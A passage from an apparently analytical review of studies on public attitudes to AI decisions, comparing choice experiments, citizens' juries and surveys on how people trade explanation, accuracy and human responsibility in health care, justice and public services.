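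Even when people compare different numbers of lives side by side, each additional life seems to count for less than the one before. Bonnefon and colleagues varied the number of pedestrians a car could save by sacrificing its passenger, from one to 100. Average approval of the sacrifice was 23% for one pedestrian, and the preference for it was already strong at five, so much of the increase came from the first few lives.

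### From one crash to millions of decisions

Direct evidence on the effect of scale is limited. These experiments concern the number of people in a single emergency, not the number of people an AI makes decisions about, which is what scale usually means for a benefits agency or an airline. In the car dilemmas, a larger number always meant more lives saved. But when an agency extends its AI from 1,000 claims to 100,000, it multiplies both correct decisions and mistakes, so someone who cares about numbers could become either more or less favourable. Nussberger and colleagues asked participants how many people each AI affected, but reported no separate result for their answers.

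Scale is also easy to confuse with exposure. Suppose half the participants in a study read about an AI that handles benefits in one distant city, and the other half read about one that handles them for the whole country. If the second half are more worried, this may be because the AI could decide about them. Researchers could avoid this problem by describing a country where none of the participants live.

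Azim Shariff, who worked on the Moral Machine, explained to Inside Science how the two meanings of scale are connected. A self-driving car constantly makes small choices about its position on the road, usually with no visible dilemma, but over millions or billions of journeys these choices determine whether more cyclists or more passengers die. Shariff and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem, after the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram.

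Suppose that when cars give cyclists slightly more room, three fewer cyclists die per billion overtakings but one more passenger dies, because the cars are closer to oncoming traffic. Over ten billion overtakings, 30 fewer cyclists and 10 more passengers would die. A regulator comparing the yearly totals would see a choice between two groups of people, even though somebody watching a car pass one cyclist would see nothing to object to.

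Human drivers each make this choice in their own way, whereas a carmaker's software repeats any mistake in every car, just as a benefits AI repeats its mistakes with every claimant. People might object more to 40 deaths caused by one faulty rule than to 40 caused by separate human misjudgements, or they might object less because an engineer can correct the rule overnight. The Moral Machine cannot show which, because it presented every crash as a separate event.

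## Choice experiments that weigh explanation against performance

In the Moral Machine, researchers inferred people's values from which of two outcomes they chose. Researchers have used the same approach to measure how much people value an explanation compared with better performance. People leaned towards accuracy on Nussberger's slider, but the slider covered only two qualities. In a choice experiment, participants can weigh explanation, performance, human oversight and price against one another.

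### How choices become weights

Part-worth utilities are scores that researchers estimate for each level of each attribute. They assume that people add up the scores of an option's levels and tend to choose the option with the higher total. A computer finds the scores that best reproduce the choices participants made. In a simple version, the logit model, the chance that somebody chooses option A over option B is:

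chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(total of A − total of B))

When two options have equal total scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers usually make the scores for each attribute average zero. A negative score means that people like that level less than the attribute's average, though they may still find it acceptable.

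Other studies report average marginal component effects. These are changes in the chance that people choose an option when one attribute varies, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. The percentage points in Horvath's study of visa and parking systems are the same kind of measure.

Many researchers also calculate how much each attribute counted overall:

weight of an attribute = (its highest part-worth − its lowest) / sum of these differences for all attributes

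An attribute's weight depends on which levels the researchers offered. A traveller choosing between two hotel rooms will mostly ignore price if the rooms cost €100 and €105, but will probably decide mainly on price if they cost €100 and €500. An attribute can therefore get a low weight either because people don't care about it or because its levels were too similar.

### Explanation and performance in Danish hospitals

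Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 Danes to imagine that a hospital used an AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. Focus groups in September 2019 had helped the researchers choose six attributes. Each participant completed 12 tasks, choosing each time between three systems or "None of these". The part-worths are in brackets:

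| Attribute | Most popular level | Least popular level | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Physician (1.900) | AI system (−1.900) | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision (1.106) | None (−0.836) | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | System tested for it (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician (0.267) | As good as a physician (−0.319) | 6.6% |
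| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment planning (−0.123) | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | AI used only for less severe disease (0.060) | Used for very severe disease too (−0.060) | 1.5% |

The published weights match a calculation that uses only the most popular level of each attribute. The usual formula gives 24.6% for explanation and 7.4% for performance, so explanation still ranks above performance.

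The part-worths also allow a direct comparison of two systems that differ only in explanation and performance:

Explainable and as good as a physician: 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787

Unexplained and significantly better: −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569

The explainable system scores 1.356 higher, so a simple logit model predicts that about 80% of people would choose it. This estimate is approximate because it assumes everyone has the average scores and ignores the option of choosing neither system. If people disagree a lot, the real share is probably closer to half.

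Partial explanations were worth much less. An AI whose decisions were less explainable than a physician's scored −0.270, only 0.57 more than one with no explanation. Matching the physician's explainability added another 1.38. The same logit predicts that about 69% would choose the explainable system over a significantly better one with a partial explanation.

Responsibility mattered even more to the Danish participants than explanation. Roughly 87% would choose an unexplained system with a physician responsible for the decision over an explainable system that bears the responsibility itself. Horvath's British participants cared little whether an official took part in decisions about visas and parking permits. However, they read about the official's share of the decision, while the Danes read about who would be responsible for it. People may also want a responsible human more when their health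 is at stake.

Performance mattered more to the most educated Danes, whose average part-worth for it was 0.659, than to the least educated, whose average was 0.179. It also mattered more to people who were hopeful about AI. But even in the most educated group, its part-worth was well below the average for explanation.

### When an AI can be worse than a doctor

Every system in the Danish study performed at least as well as a physician. To get an explanation, participants therefore only ever had to give up performance beyond a physician's level, and 89% of them already had at least some trust in physicians.

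For example, suppose the researchers had added an AI that is much worse than a physician, with a part-worth 2 points (an invented figure) below that of an AI that is as good as a physician. The gap between the best and worst performance would grow from 0.586 to 2.586. The weight of performance would then rise from 7% to 26%, and that of explanation would fall from 25% to 20%, even though nobody's view of explanations had changed. The prediction of 80% would also stay the same.

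Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that a wider range of performance would probably have given performance more weight. They left out worse systems because they did not expect hospitals to adopt them, given likely resistance from staff and possible legal challenges. That is sensible for a study of what patients want from an AI that has already passed a safety test, but it makes the 6.6% a poor measure of whether patients care how well an AI performs in general.

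The levels were also vague. One participant may have taken "significantly better" to mean two more correct diagnoses in a hundred, and another twenty. The researchers avoided percentages because people might misunderstand them and because they suggest more precision than hospitals have, so nobody can calculate from the Danish data how many extra mistakes people would accept for an explanation. In Horvath's visa experiment, which did use percentages, information about how the algorithm works was worth about four percentage points of accuracy.

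A more recent American study used a wider range. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 adults between December 2024 and January 2025. Participants imagined going to a clinic with a rash, where an AI would make an initial diagnosis from a photograph. They chose between two visits six times:

| Change | Effect on the chance of choosing a visit, in percentage points |
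|---|---|
| AI as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | +19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| Clinician present | +18.4 |
| AI trained on data representative of the US population, instead of no information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator | +11.1 |
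| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | +7.8 |

Participants chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without one. The best performance had a much larger effect than the presence of a clinician, and Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most.

That conclusion depends on including an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than a clinician's presence does. If the Americans, like the Danes, had seen only systems at least as good as a doctor, human oversight would have mattered more than performance. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, people strongly want a human involved and care less about improvements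 beyond the level of an ordinary doctor.

However, having a clinician present is different from making a physician responsible, and a rash is a fairly minor problem. The American study also did not vary explanation, so it can't show whether explanation would still outweigh performance if some systems were worse than a doctor.

### The Singapore study and other research on health care

The closest replication comes from Singapore. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the Danish questionnaire and surveyed 596 people between August and October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The Danish figures below use the usual formula, to match Singapore's:

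| Attribute | Denmark | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 48% | 31.5% |
| Explanation | 25% | 27.7% |
| Discrimination | 15% | 15.9% |
| Performance | 7% | about 9% |
| Severity of disease | 2% | about 11% |
| Type of decision | 3% | about 5% |

Explanation again had about three times the weight of performance. The participants belonged to a panel that regularly answers questions about health and ethics, so they may have thought more about these issues than most Singaporeans.

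Toh and colleagues conclude that Singaporeans preferred explainability more strongly than having the doctor responsible. They base this on a fully explainable AI having the highest single part-worth, but that may result from how part-worths are constructed. If an attribute's part-worths average zero, the best level gets exactly half of the gap between best and worst when there are two levels, and up to two thirds when there are three. The full gap, which the weights reflect, was larger for responsibility.

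The Singapore study shows that the Danish result was not limited to Denmark or to the years before ChatGPT. Like the Danish study, it only included systems at least as good as a doctor, so it does not show how people weigh explanation against performance when a system is worse than a doctor.

Most other studies in health care found that performance mattered more than explanation. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies published up to March 2026, which covered 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness, a category that includes accuracy, was the most important attribute for 17 of these uses. By the review's classification, ten of the studies varied both effectiveness and explainability. Effectiveness came first in eight of them, all except the Danish and Singapore studies. In a 2026 study of 396 Chinese patients, explainability came last.

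This majority isn't conclusive, because a wide range can exaggerate the weight of effectiveness and a narrow one can hide it. Zhang and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. Few patients would accept an AI that is wrong 40% of the time to save half an hour.

Results also conflict within medicine. The British citizens' juries favoured accuracy over explainability, but *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes research by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, at 29.5% to 16.0%. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people content to rely on an AI's record, though people who seek out AI may differ from others in many ways.

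### Whether algorithms have to meet a higher standard

Participants in the Danish study judged only AI systems, so their choices can't show whether they would have accepted the same performance from a human. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested this with about 9,000 Americans. Some participants chose among judges and algorithms that decide which defendants stay in jail before trial, and others among bank managers and algorithms that decide on loans. Every participant saw ten pairs, each with two humans, two algorithms or one of each.

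The decision-makers varied in how many released defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers defaulted. They also varied in how many white and minority people they wrongly jailed or refused a loan. In the jail scenario, each extra percentage point on these measures lowered the chance that people chose a decision-maker by the following amounts:

| Measure | Effect of one extra percentage point |
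|---|---|
| Crime by released defendants | −1.1 points |
| Minority defendants wrongly jailed | −0.8 |
| White defendants wrongly jailed | −0.6 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.2 |

When participants compared a human with an algorithm, the effects of crime and wrongful jailing were virtually the same for both. These effects were slightly weaker when participants compared two algorithms than when they compared two humans. People therefore did not penalise an algorithm more heavily than a human for each additional mistake.

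When algorithms and humans performed equally well on average, participants still chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for jail decisions and 4.3 for loans. To be chosen as often as a judge, an algorithm needed a crime rate 8 percentage points lower.

The preference for humans depended on what people believed about the real world. In the jail scenario, about 40% of participants thought that humans were both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and they chose the human 63% of the time. About a third thought the same of algorithms and chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Participants may have doubted the figures in the experiment and relied partly on their own expectations. If so, evidence they trusted might reduce the preference for humans. This preference was also almost three times as strong among Republicans as among Democrats.

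Asking people directly can give a different answer from a choice experiment. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) cites a radiology study in which the acceptable error rate was 6.8% for an AI and 11.3% for humans. The paper's own experiment found no such double standard. In May and June 2024, 181 people, most of them with a retinal disease, ranked 13 ways of reading eye scans. They cared about the error rate, which ranged from 5% to 20%, and about whether the result was checked. On average, they were almost indifferent between a human and an AI as the first reader.

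Bansak and Paulson also found that participants' choices didn't match their stated priorities. In the jail scenario, 26% named fairness as their top priority and 20% named avoiding wrongful detention. Yet removing a gap of 20 percentage points between white and minority defendants' rates of wrongful detention influenced choices only as much as cutting both rates by about 3 points. Participants had to work out the gap from two figures, which may have reduced its influence. The experiment did not vary explanation, so it can't show whether people also overstate how much they value explanation.

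### What consumers and companies would give up

Researchers can also measure how much people value an explanation by how much they will pay for it. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König and colleagues (2022) asked more than 1,000 Germans to choose between personal AI assistants. Participants valued explainability, but a small cost was enough to offset its appeal. They hardly cared about energy efficiency.

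Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 833 Japanese adults. Transparency affected their choices most, ahead of performance, although high prices put them off. The lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, nevertheless called transparency a secondary concern for many consumers. People who believed they controlled what happened in their lives gave transparency more weight. Lyons and colleagues similarly found that people with a stronger desire for control were keener on human reviewers.

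The German and Japanese results are compatible, because someone can prefer a clear assistant to a more capable one and still refuse to pay much for either. The Japanese study measured performance by user satisfaction rather than accuracy. Choosing an assistant also differs from being subject to an AI's decisions, because a dissatisfied customer can cancel a subscription but a benefit claimant can't take their claim to another agency.

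Industry experts who chose an AI to support aircraft turbine maintenance had very different priorities. In a 2020 study by Wanner and colleagues, which Ploug and colleagues summarise, the experts gave performance a weight of 61%, explainability 20% and the effort of introducing the system 19%. They may have cared most about performance because a turbine failure can be catastrophic, or because they were choosing a tool for professionals rather than receiving a decision about themselves. The results may also differ because the study did not include responsibility, the attribute that dominated the Danish results.

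### Disease severity and the four features

Disease severity, the closest thing to stakes in the Danish study, had a weight of only 1.5%, which is surprising because high stakes did change people's answers in Nussberger's experiments. But the Danish attribute described which cases a hospital would use the AI for, not how ill the participant was. Its low weight means that people on average cared little whether the AI also handled very severe disease. They may still have wanted an explanation more in those cases, but the published averages don't show whether they did.

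An average near zero can also occur when groups disagree strongly, because their preferences partly cancel out. Danes with the least education preferred an AI that handled only less severe disease (0.122), while those with the most education preferred one that also handled severe disease (−0.226 on the same scale).

The experiment on eye scans shows how large this effect can be. The average part-worths of a human and an AI first reader were 0.012 and −0.012, which would give this attribute a weight of about 0.5%. Clinton and colleagues report 10.9%, apparently because they calculated a weight for each person and then averaged the weights. People who prefer a human and people who prefer an AI both add to a weight calculated this way, whereas their part-worths offset each other when averaged. Random errors in people's rankings also add to it. The Singapore weights also appear to be averages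 of individual weights, which may partly explain why severity reached 11% there.

Most choice experiments leave out reversibility, required expertise, personal exposure and scale. Zhang and colleagues sorted 163 attributes from the studies they reviewed into 13 categories, such as privacy, cost and response time, none of which covers any of these four features. The American study of rashes compared the AI's skill with that of general practitioners and specialists, but the decision always required the same expertise. Horvath's experiment on public services, outside health care, is an exception because it varied the right to appeal.

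A few studies contain indirect evidence on personal exposure. More than a third of the Danish participants had a chronic illness, and one in seven had stayed in hospital in the past year. Neither group weighted explanation, performance or any other attribute significantly differently from everyone else. In Singapore, explanation had a weight of 25.9% among people with a chronic disease and 28.3% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Illness is only a rough measure of exposure, because someone with asthma may be no more likely than a healthy person to have an AI choose their treatment. The people who ranked ways of reading eye scans were closer to such a decision, but only 7% had no macular disease, too few for a useful comparison.

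## Citizens' juries and opinion surveys

People usually complete a choice experiment within minutes and hear no arguments. The 36 members of the two British citizens' juries of February 2019 heard evidence for two days before they considered any particular decision. Between them, four expert witnesses explained the law and the technology and made the cases for accuracy and for explanations. A fifth later described the kind of explanation each system might give.

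The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to match England's population and its views on AI. Before the juries began, 23 jurors (64%) were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate, the same share as in the national survey of 2,074 adults.

### Four decisions and three systems

The jurors voted on four scenarios, each with the same three systems. Van der Veer and colleagues describe the systems' accuracy relative to human experts, and *Project explAIn* (2019) gives the figures. That report is by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, which co-commissioned the juries, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

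| Votes for each system | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Shortlisting job applicants | Selecting offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate (below experts), full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 85% accurate (like experts), partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% accurate (above experts), no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

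The organisers picked these figures to give jurors a clear choice, not to describe real systems. The fully explained system makes 25 mistakes in 100 cases and the unexplained one makes 5. Even if nobody notices the unexplained system's mistakes, users of the explained one would have to catch and correct 20 of its 25, or 80%, to do equally well.

The two juries voted alike except on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system and the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three. People who deliberate together influence one another, so the 36 votes provide less information than 36 separate interviews would.

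### The jurors' reasons

In the health scenarios, jurors thought mainly about the consequences of a mistake. A missed stroke can kill, and a badly matched kidney is lost to someone else who could have used it. Many saw little use for an explanation. The Coventry jurors wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". One juror noted that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors made the diagnosis. A patient also can't change the medical facts behind a kidney match.

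In the other two scenarios, jurors had several uses for an explanation:

- A rejected applicant could learn which skills to improve, and an offender could learn what to work on.
- People could check whether a system had picked up prejudices from past decisions.
- Someone who thought the reason for a decision was wrong could challenge it.

In recruitment and criminal justice, accuracy also seemed less meaningful to jurors. They doubted that a vacancy has a single best candidate, and one thought accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were so subjective. Some jurors, however, expected the unexplained system to remove individual police officers' biases or to protect the public better.

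A few jurors raised doubts about unexplained systems in medicine too. One pointed out that doctors give kidneys only to people well enough to receive them, so there is little data on how sicker patients would do. A system trained on past transplants could therefore keep rejecting sicker patients, and testing its accuracy on past cases wouldn't reveal this. Others asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis.

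On the last day, the jurors answered general questions about AI decisions. None thought organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one wanted explanations where a human would not normally give one. Using human practice as the standard is debatable, because a doctor who doesn't volunteer reasons can usually supply some when a patient asks, while a system that gives no explanation can't.

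The RSA, the charity that commissioned the survey of 2,074 adults, also ran its own juries. According to the RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, participants worried about a lack of explanation in recruitment and a lack of empathy in health care, and they wanted human oversight in criminal justice. This fits the 2019 votes fairly well, although empathy was not an option in those votes.

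### Reading the votes against the four features

The entries below are an interpretation of the scenarios, because the jurors were not asked to rate reversibility, required expertise, personal exposure or scale. Other readers might fill in some cells differently.

| | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Low | Low | Fairly high, since applicants can try elsewhere | Fairly low, since a conviction has lasting effects |
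| Required expertise | High | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Personal exposure | Moderate, rising with age | Low for most people | High for people of working age | Low for most people |
| Scale | Many patients across the NHS | A waiting list | One company's applicants | One force's suspects |
| Votes for the most accurate system | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

Personal exposure doesn't account for the votes. Most people are unlikely ever to need a kidney or face prosecution, yet jurors voted in opposite ways on the two. Reversibility accounts for the votes only partly, because jurors wanted an explanation for prosecution decisions even though a wrongful prosecution is hard to undo. The scenarios are too vague about scale to test its effect.

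Required expertise fits the results best, and it agrees with Nussberger and colleagues' tentative finding that people favour accuracy more when a decision seems to need expertise. But with only four scenarios, any other difference between medicine and the other two fields fits equally well. The medical decisions also relied on scientific measurements, and patients could do less to change the result next time. Jurors mentioned both of these differences but rarely spoke of training.

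The witnesses also differed between the fields. Only the health scenarios had witnesses close to the people affected, namely the kidney patient and a support worker at the Stroke Association. A patient who fears a failed transplant makes a vivid case for accuracy. A rejected applicant might have made an equally vivid case for explanations, which would have widened the gap between the fields, or might have cared most about not being wrongly rejected. It is impossible to tell from the votes how much of the gap the witnesses caused.

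### Why the Danish experiment gave a different answer

The jurors preferred accuracy in medicine, but the Danes in the choice experiment by Ploug and colleagues gave explanation about three times the weight of performance. Much of this conflict comes from the options each group was given. The Danes could choose an AI that was as good as a physician and just as explainable. The jurors had no such option, because their fully explainable system was worse than an expert and their expert-level system was only partly explainable.

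The Danish part-worths predict that about 80% of people would choose the fully explained, physician-level system over a significantly better one with no explanation. But if the first system gives only a partial explanation, as in the juries, its score falls to −0.270 − 0.319 = −0.589, almost the same as the unexplained system's −0.569.

Danes given the same choice as the jurors would therefore have split about evenly. The jurors preferred the unexplained system to the partly explained one by 31 votes to 5 in the stroke case and by 33 to 2 in the kidney case, so the options offered explain only part of the difference between the jurors and the Danes.

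How the improvement was described may explain some of the remaining difference. Jurors knew that the most accurate system would make 5 mistakes per 100 cases instead of 15, while the Danes read only that an AI was "significantly better".

Deliberation is another possible cause. Jurors had time to consider what a patient would do with an explanation, and many concluded that it would be very little. The Jefferson Center, which helped to run the juries, quotes a Coventry juror who felt "like quite an expert" afterwards. However, van der Veer and colleagues report no votes on the scenarios from before jurors heard the evidence, so it is unclear whether anyone changed their mind. Learning about a system can also raise general support for it. TechRound describes a consultation on AI in social care in which support grew as people understood how the system worked and how reviews took place.

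The doctor's role also differed between the two studies. In the kidney scenario, jurors assumed that a doctor would tell patients the result and answer their questions, so they may have felt they were giving up the system's explanation but not the conversation with the doctor. In the Danish experiment, the physician's own explanation was the standard for the AI's, and the researchers varied whether a physician would be responsible, so participants could not assume it.

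The groups' different perspectives are a less likely cause. The Danes imagined being patients, while the jurors voted on what the NHS should use. Krügel and colleagues found that people favour accuracy more when they take a patient's perspective, which would have made the Danes favour it more than the jurors did, but they favoured it less.

### From the juries to UK guidance

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute held the juries to inform guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. In March 2019 they discussed the results with 57 people from industry, government and charities. Some questioned whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis themselves. The two organisations accept that the scenarios may have encouraged jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision. The juries may also, they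 concede, have overemphasised accuracy and left out how systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

The people from industry mostly saw cost, rather than technical feasibility, as the obstacle to explaining AI decisions. If they were right, organisations will more often have to choose between explaining decisions and saving money than between explanations and accuracy. The jurors voted only on the trade-off with accuracy, although several mentioned that leaving out explanations would save staff time and public money.

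ICO and The Alan Turing Institute concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every decision. They listed seven relevant circumstances:

- how urgent the decision is
- how serious its impact is
- whether the person can change the factors behind it
- how much room there is for bias
- how much room there is for interpretation
- whether the data come from science or from social life
- whether the person receiving the explanation is an expert

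Impact corresponds to stakes, but the list leaves out personal exposure and scale, and it includes reversibility at most indirectly. It mentions the recipient's expertise, not the expertise a decision requires.

The finished guidance (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2020) does not exempt medicine, and one of its annexes is a worked example of how to explain a cancer diagnosis. The guidance sets out good practice but is not a statutory code (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *The basics of explaining AI*). The online version (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with AI*) is under review because of a data protection law that took effect in June 2025. The ICO must now also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected later in 2026.

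Van der Veer and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the votes. They argue that a rule entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision may go against citizens' preferences and interests, and that policymakers should set different rules for different fields. The votes show that informed people can reject a universal rule, but a legal right to an explanation mainly protects people who receive a wrong decision, a small minority when a system is 95% accurate. A majority could reasonably want such a system and still owe that minority a way to find out what went wrong.

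### How the question changes the answer

Most surveys find that people prefer explainable AI, which seems to contradict the juries. But the surveys differ a lot in how much accuracy respondents are asked to give up for an explanation. At one extreme, Diprose and colleagues, in a survey discussed by van der Veer and colleagues, found that 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI to AI that isn't explainable, but did not ask them to give up any accuracy.

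In the largest survey of patients, respondents were told that an AI with clear reasoning would be less accurate, but not by how much. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, analysed questionnaires from 13,806 people at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, collected between February and November 2023. One question offered a choice between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose reasoning is clear and one with "a higher accuracy" whose reasoning is not. The explainable AI was preferred by 70.2% of respondents overall and by a majority on every continent, from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

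Busch and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, but their survey question did not specify its size. A patient who imagined 95% accuracy for the explainable AI and 96% for the alternative could choose the explainable one, yet side with most of the jurors in favour of the more accurate AI when the figures were 75% and 95%. The survey and jury results are therefore compatible, but neither shows how large the gap in accuracy would have to be for the patient to switch.

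In the United Kingdom, Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) asked about AI decisions in general. Respondents read that AI often aims to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that it may not always be possible to explain its decisions. They then picked the statement closest to their view:

| Statement | Share in November 2022 |
|---|---|
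| The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation | 10% |
| In some circumstances there should be an explanation, even if it makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
| There should always be an explanation, even if it makes all AI decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

The institutes conclude that the public values explainability over accuracy. However, the people who chose the last statement rejected AI decisions altogether, so their answers don't show how they would trade accuracy against explainability. The second statement is also consistent with the jurors' choices, since someone who wants an unexplained system for kidney transplants and an explained one for criminal justice wants explanations "in some circumstances". The survey does conflict with the juries on the third statement, which 22% of the public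 chose, because no juror wanted explanations in every context.

The first survey took place before ChatGPT was released (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). The researchers repeated it with 3,513 people in October and November 2024, by which time 40% had used a chatbot of this kind. The institute's second report, also called *How do people feel about AI?*, found that only 8% now put accuracy first, while 37% wanted humans to decide and about another 25% wanted an explanation in every case. The two samples differ in composition, so small changes mean little, but people were clearly still not content with unexplained decisions after two years of chatbots.

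An American study by Khullar and colleagues, which Busch and colleagues cite, approached the question from the other side. It asked how comfortable people would be with a highly accurate AI diagnosis that came without an explanation, and 42% were uncomfortable. The results for medicine line up roughly with how much accuracy the question put at risk:

| Respondents | What they read about accuracy | Result |
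|---|---|---|
| 170 physicians | Nothing about a loss of accuracy | 88% preferred explainable AI |
| Patients in 43 countries | "High" with an explanation, "higher" without | 70% preferred explainable AI |
| American patients | "Highly accurate" without an explanation | 42% were uncomfortable |
| 36 British jurors, on strokes | 75% or 85% with some explanation, 95% without | 14% chose a system with some explanation |

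The wording of the questions may explain this pattern, but the respondents also differed in nationality, profession and how much they knew. Van der Veer and colleagues note, for example, that doctors may want explanations because they are accountable for their decisions and must justify them to patients. A survey could isolate the effect of the wording by asking randomly assigned groups the same question with different accuracy figures.

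One result from the British survey supports the juries' distinction between fields without relying on any trade-off. In 2024, 41% of respondents worried about a lack of transparency when AI assesses cancer risk from a scan, compared with 54% when it assesses benefit claims and 54% when it assesses loans.

### Stakes and personal exposure in surveys

The patients in the 43-country survey accepted AI less often for more serious illnesses. About 89% would allow it for minor illnesses such as colds, 61% for moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34% for severe ones such as cancer. Busch and colleagues mention another survey, of 2,675 patients, in which severity made no significant difference.

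*Factors Influencing Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, compared low and high stakes across a wider range of decisions. Its sample was 1,921 people in 20 countries, recruited through social media, with an average age of 26. Participants said how likely they were to trust and recommend algorithms in six low-stakes cases, such as choosing music or restaurants, and six high-stakes ones, such as hiring or controlling a car's brakes.

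Participants trusted the algorithms more when the stakes were low. The published effect is *d* = 0.22, but this appears to be the model's estimate for someone who got every question on a statistics test wrong. For someone who got half of them right, the same model implies a gap of about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, or *d* of about 0.7. The more statistics participants knew, the more they trusted algorithms with restaurants and the less with court cases. Low-stakes choices such as what to eat are also easier to reverse and need less training, so the gap may not come from stakes alone.

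The study found no overall effect of explainability, but its test was weak. The explanation was one sentence, such as a statement that the software uses "clustering statistical techniques" and has been good at predicting which candidates to select. This names a method but gives no reason for any decision. It also mentions good performance, and one might have expected that alone to increase trust.

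Busch and colleagues also found a large difference by health, a rough measure of personal exposure to medical AI. Of the 199 patients who described their health as very poor and answered the question, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. The researchers suggest that people become more cautious as AI becomes more likely to affect their own care, but they also offer other explanations, such as depression or bad experiences with hospitals. Preferences for explainable AI were similar across groups, so poor health was associated with less acceptance of AI but not with a clearly different view of the trade-off.

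The same survey may also bear on reversibility. In it, 47% of patients said they would rather an AI made frequent false alarms than missed diagnoses, and 36% preferred the opposite. A false alarm is usually easier to put right, because another test can rule out the disease. But a missed diagnosis also tends to do more harm, so the answers could just as well reflect how serious the harm is.

In the British survey of 2024, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. Many Black respondents feared that the police would accuse innocent people. The difference looks like an effect of exposure, since these systems have often been less accurate for people with darker skin. People on low incomes, who are more likely to claim benefits, also had a less favourable view of AI that assesses claims. But they viewed the other uses of AI less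 favourably too, which suggests that exposure to benefit decisions is not the main reason.

### Comparisons with human decision-makers

The jurors had to choose an automated system, whereas respondents to the British survey could insist on a human. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, directly compared automated decisions with ones involving humans in an experiment with 2,100 Hungarians. Participants trusted decisions with human involvement more in medicine, hiring and transport, but not in financial investment.

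The order of survey questions can change how people judge AI against humans. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment in which more than 11,000 people in eight European countries estimated how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI when applying for a public-sector job. Those asked about AI first worried more about human recruiters, and those asked about humans first worried less about AI. A survey that asks only about AI therefore omits a comparison that would make some people view AI more favourably.

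For the same reason, a single poll figure is weak evidence of how attitudes have changed. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (May 2026), a British poll, found that 74% of consumers had used AI recently but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI. In the RSA's survey, from 2018 or earlier, 26% were comfortable with fully automating more decisions. Comfort has not necessarily fallen, because the RSA asked people to suppose that systems were becoming more accurate and consistent.

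## What people do when AI systems are in use

People who answer a survey about an AI decision usually have no personal stake in it. But in 2020, two algorithms made decisions that mattered greatly to the people affected, who protested until humans took over. One was a statistical model that set exam grades in England, and the other was a simple scoring rule that ranked staff for vaccination at Stanford's hospital in California, so neither was a modern AI system.

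### Exam grades in England

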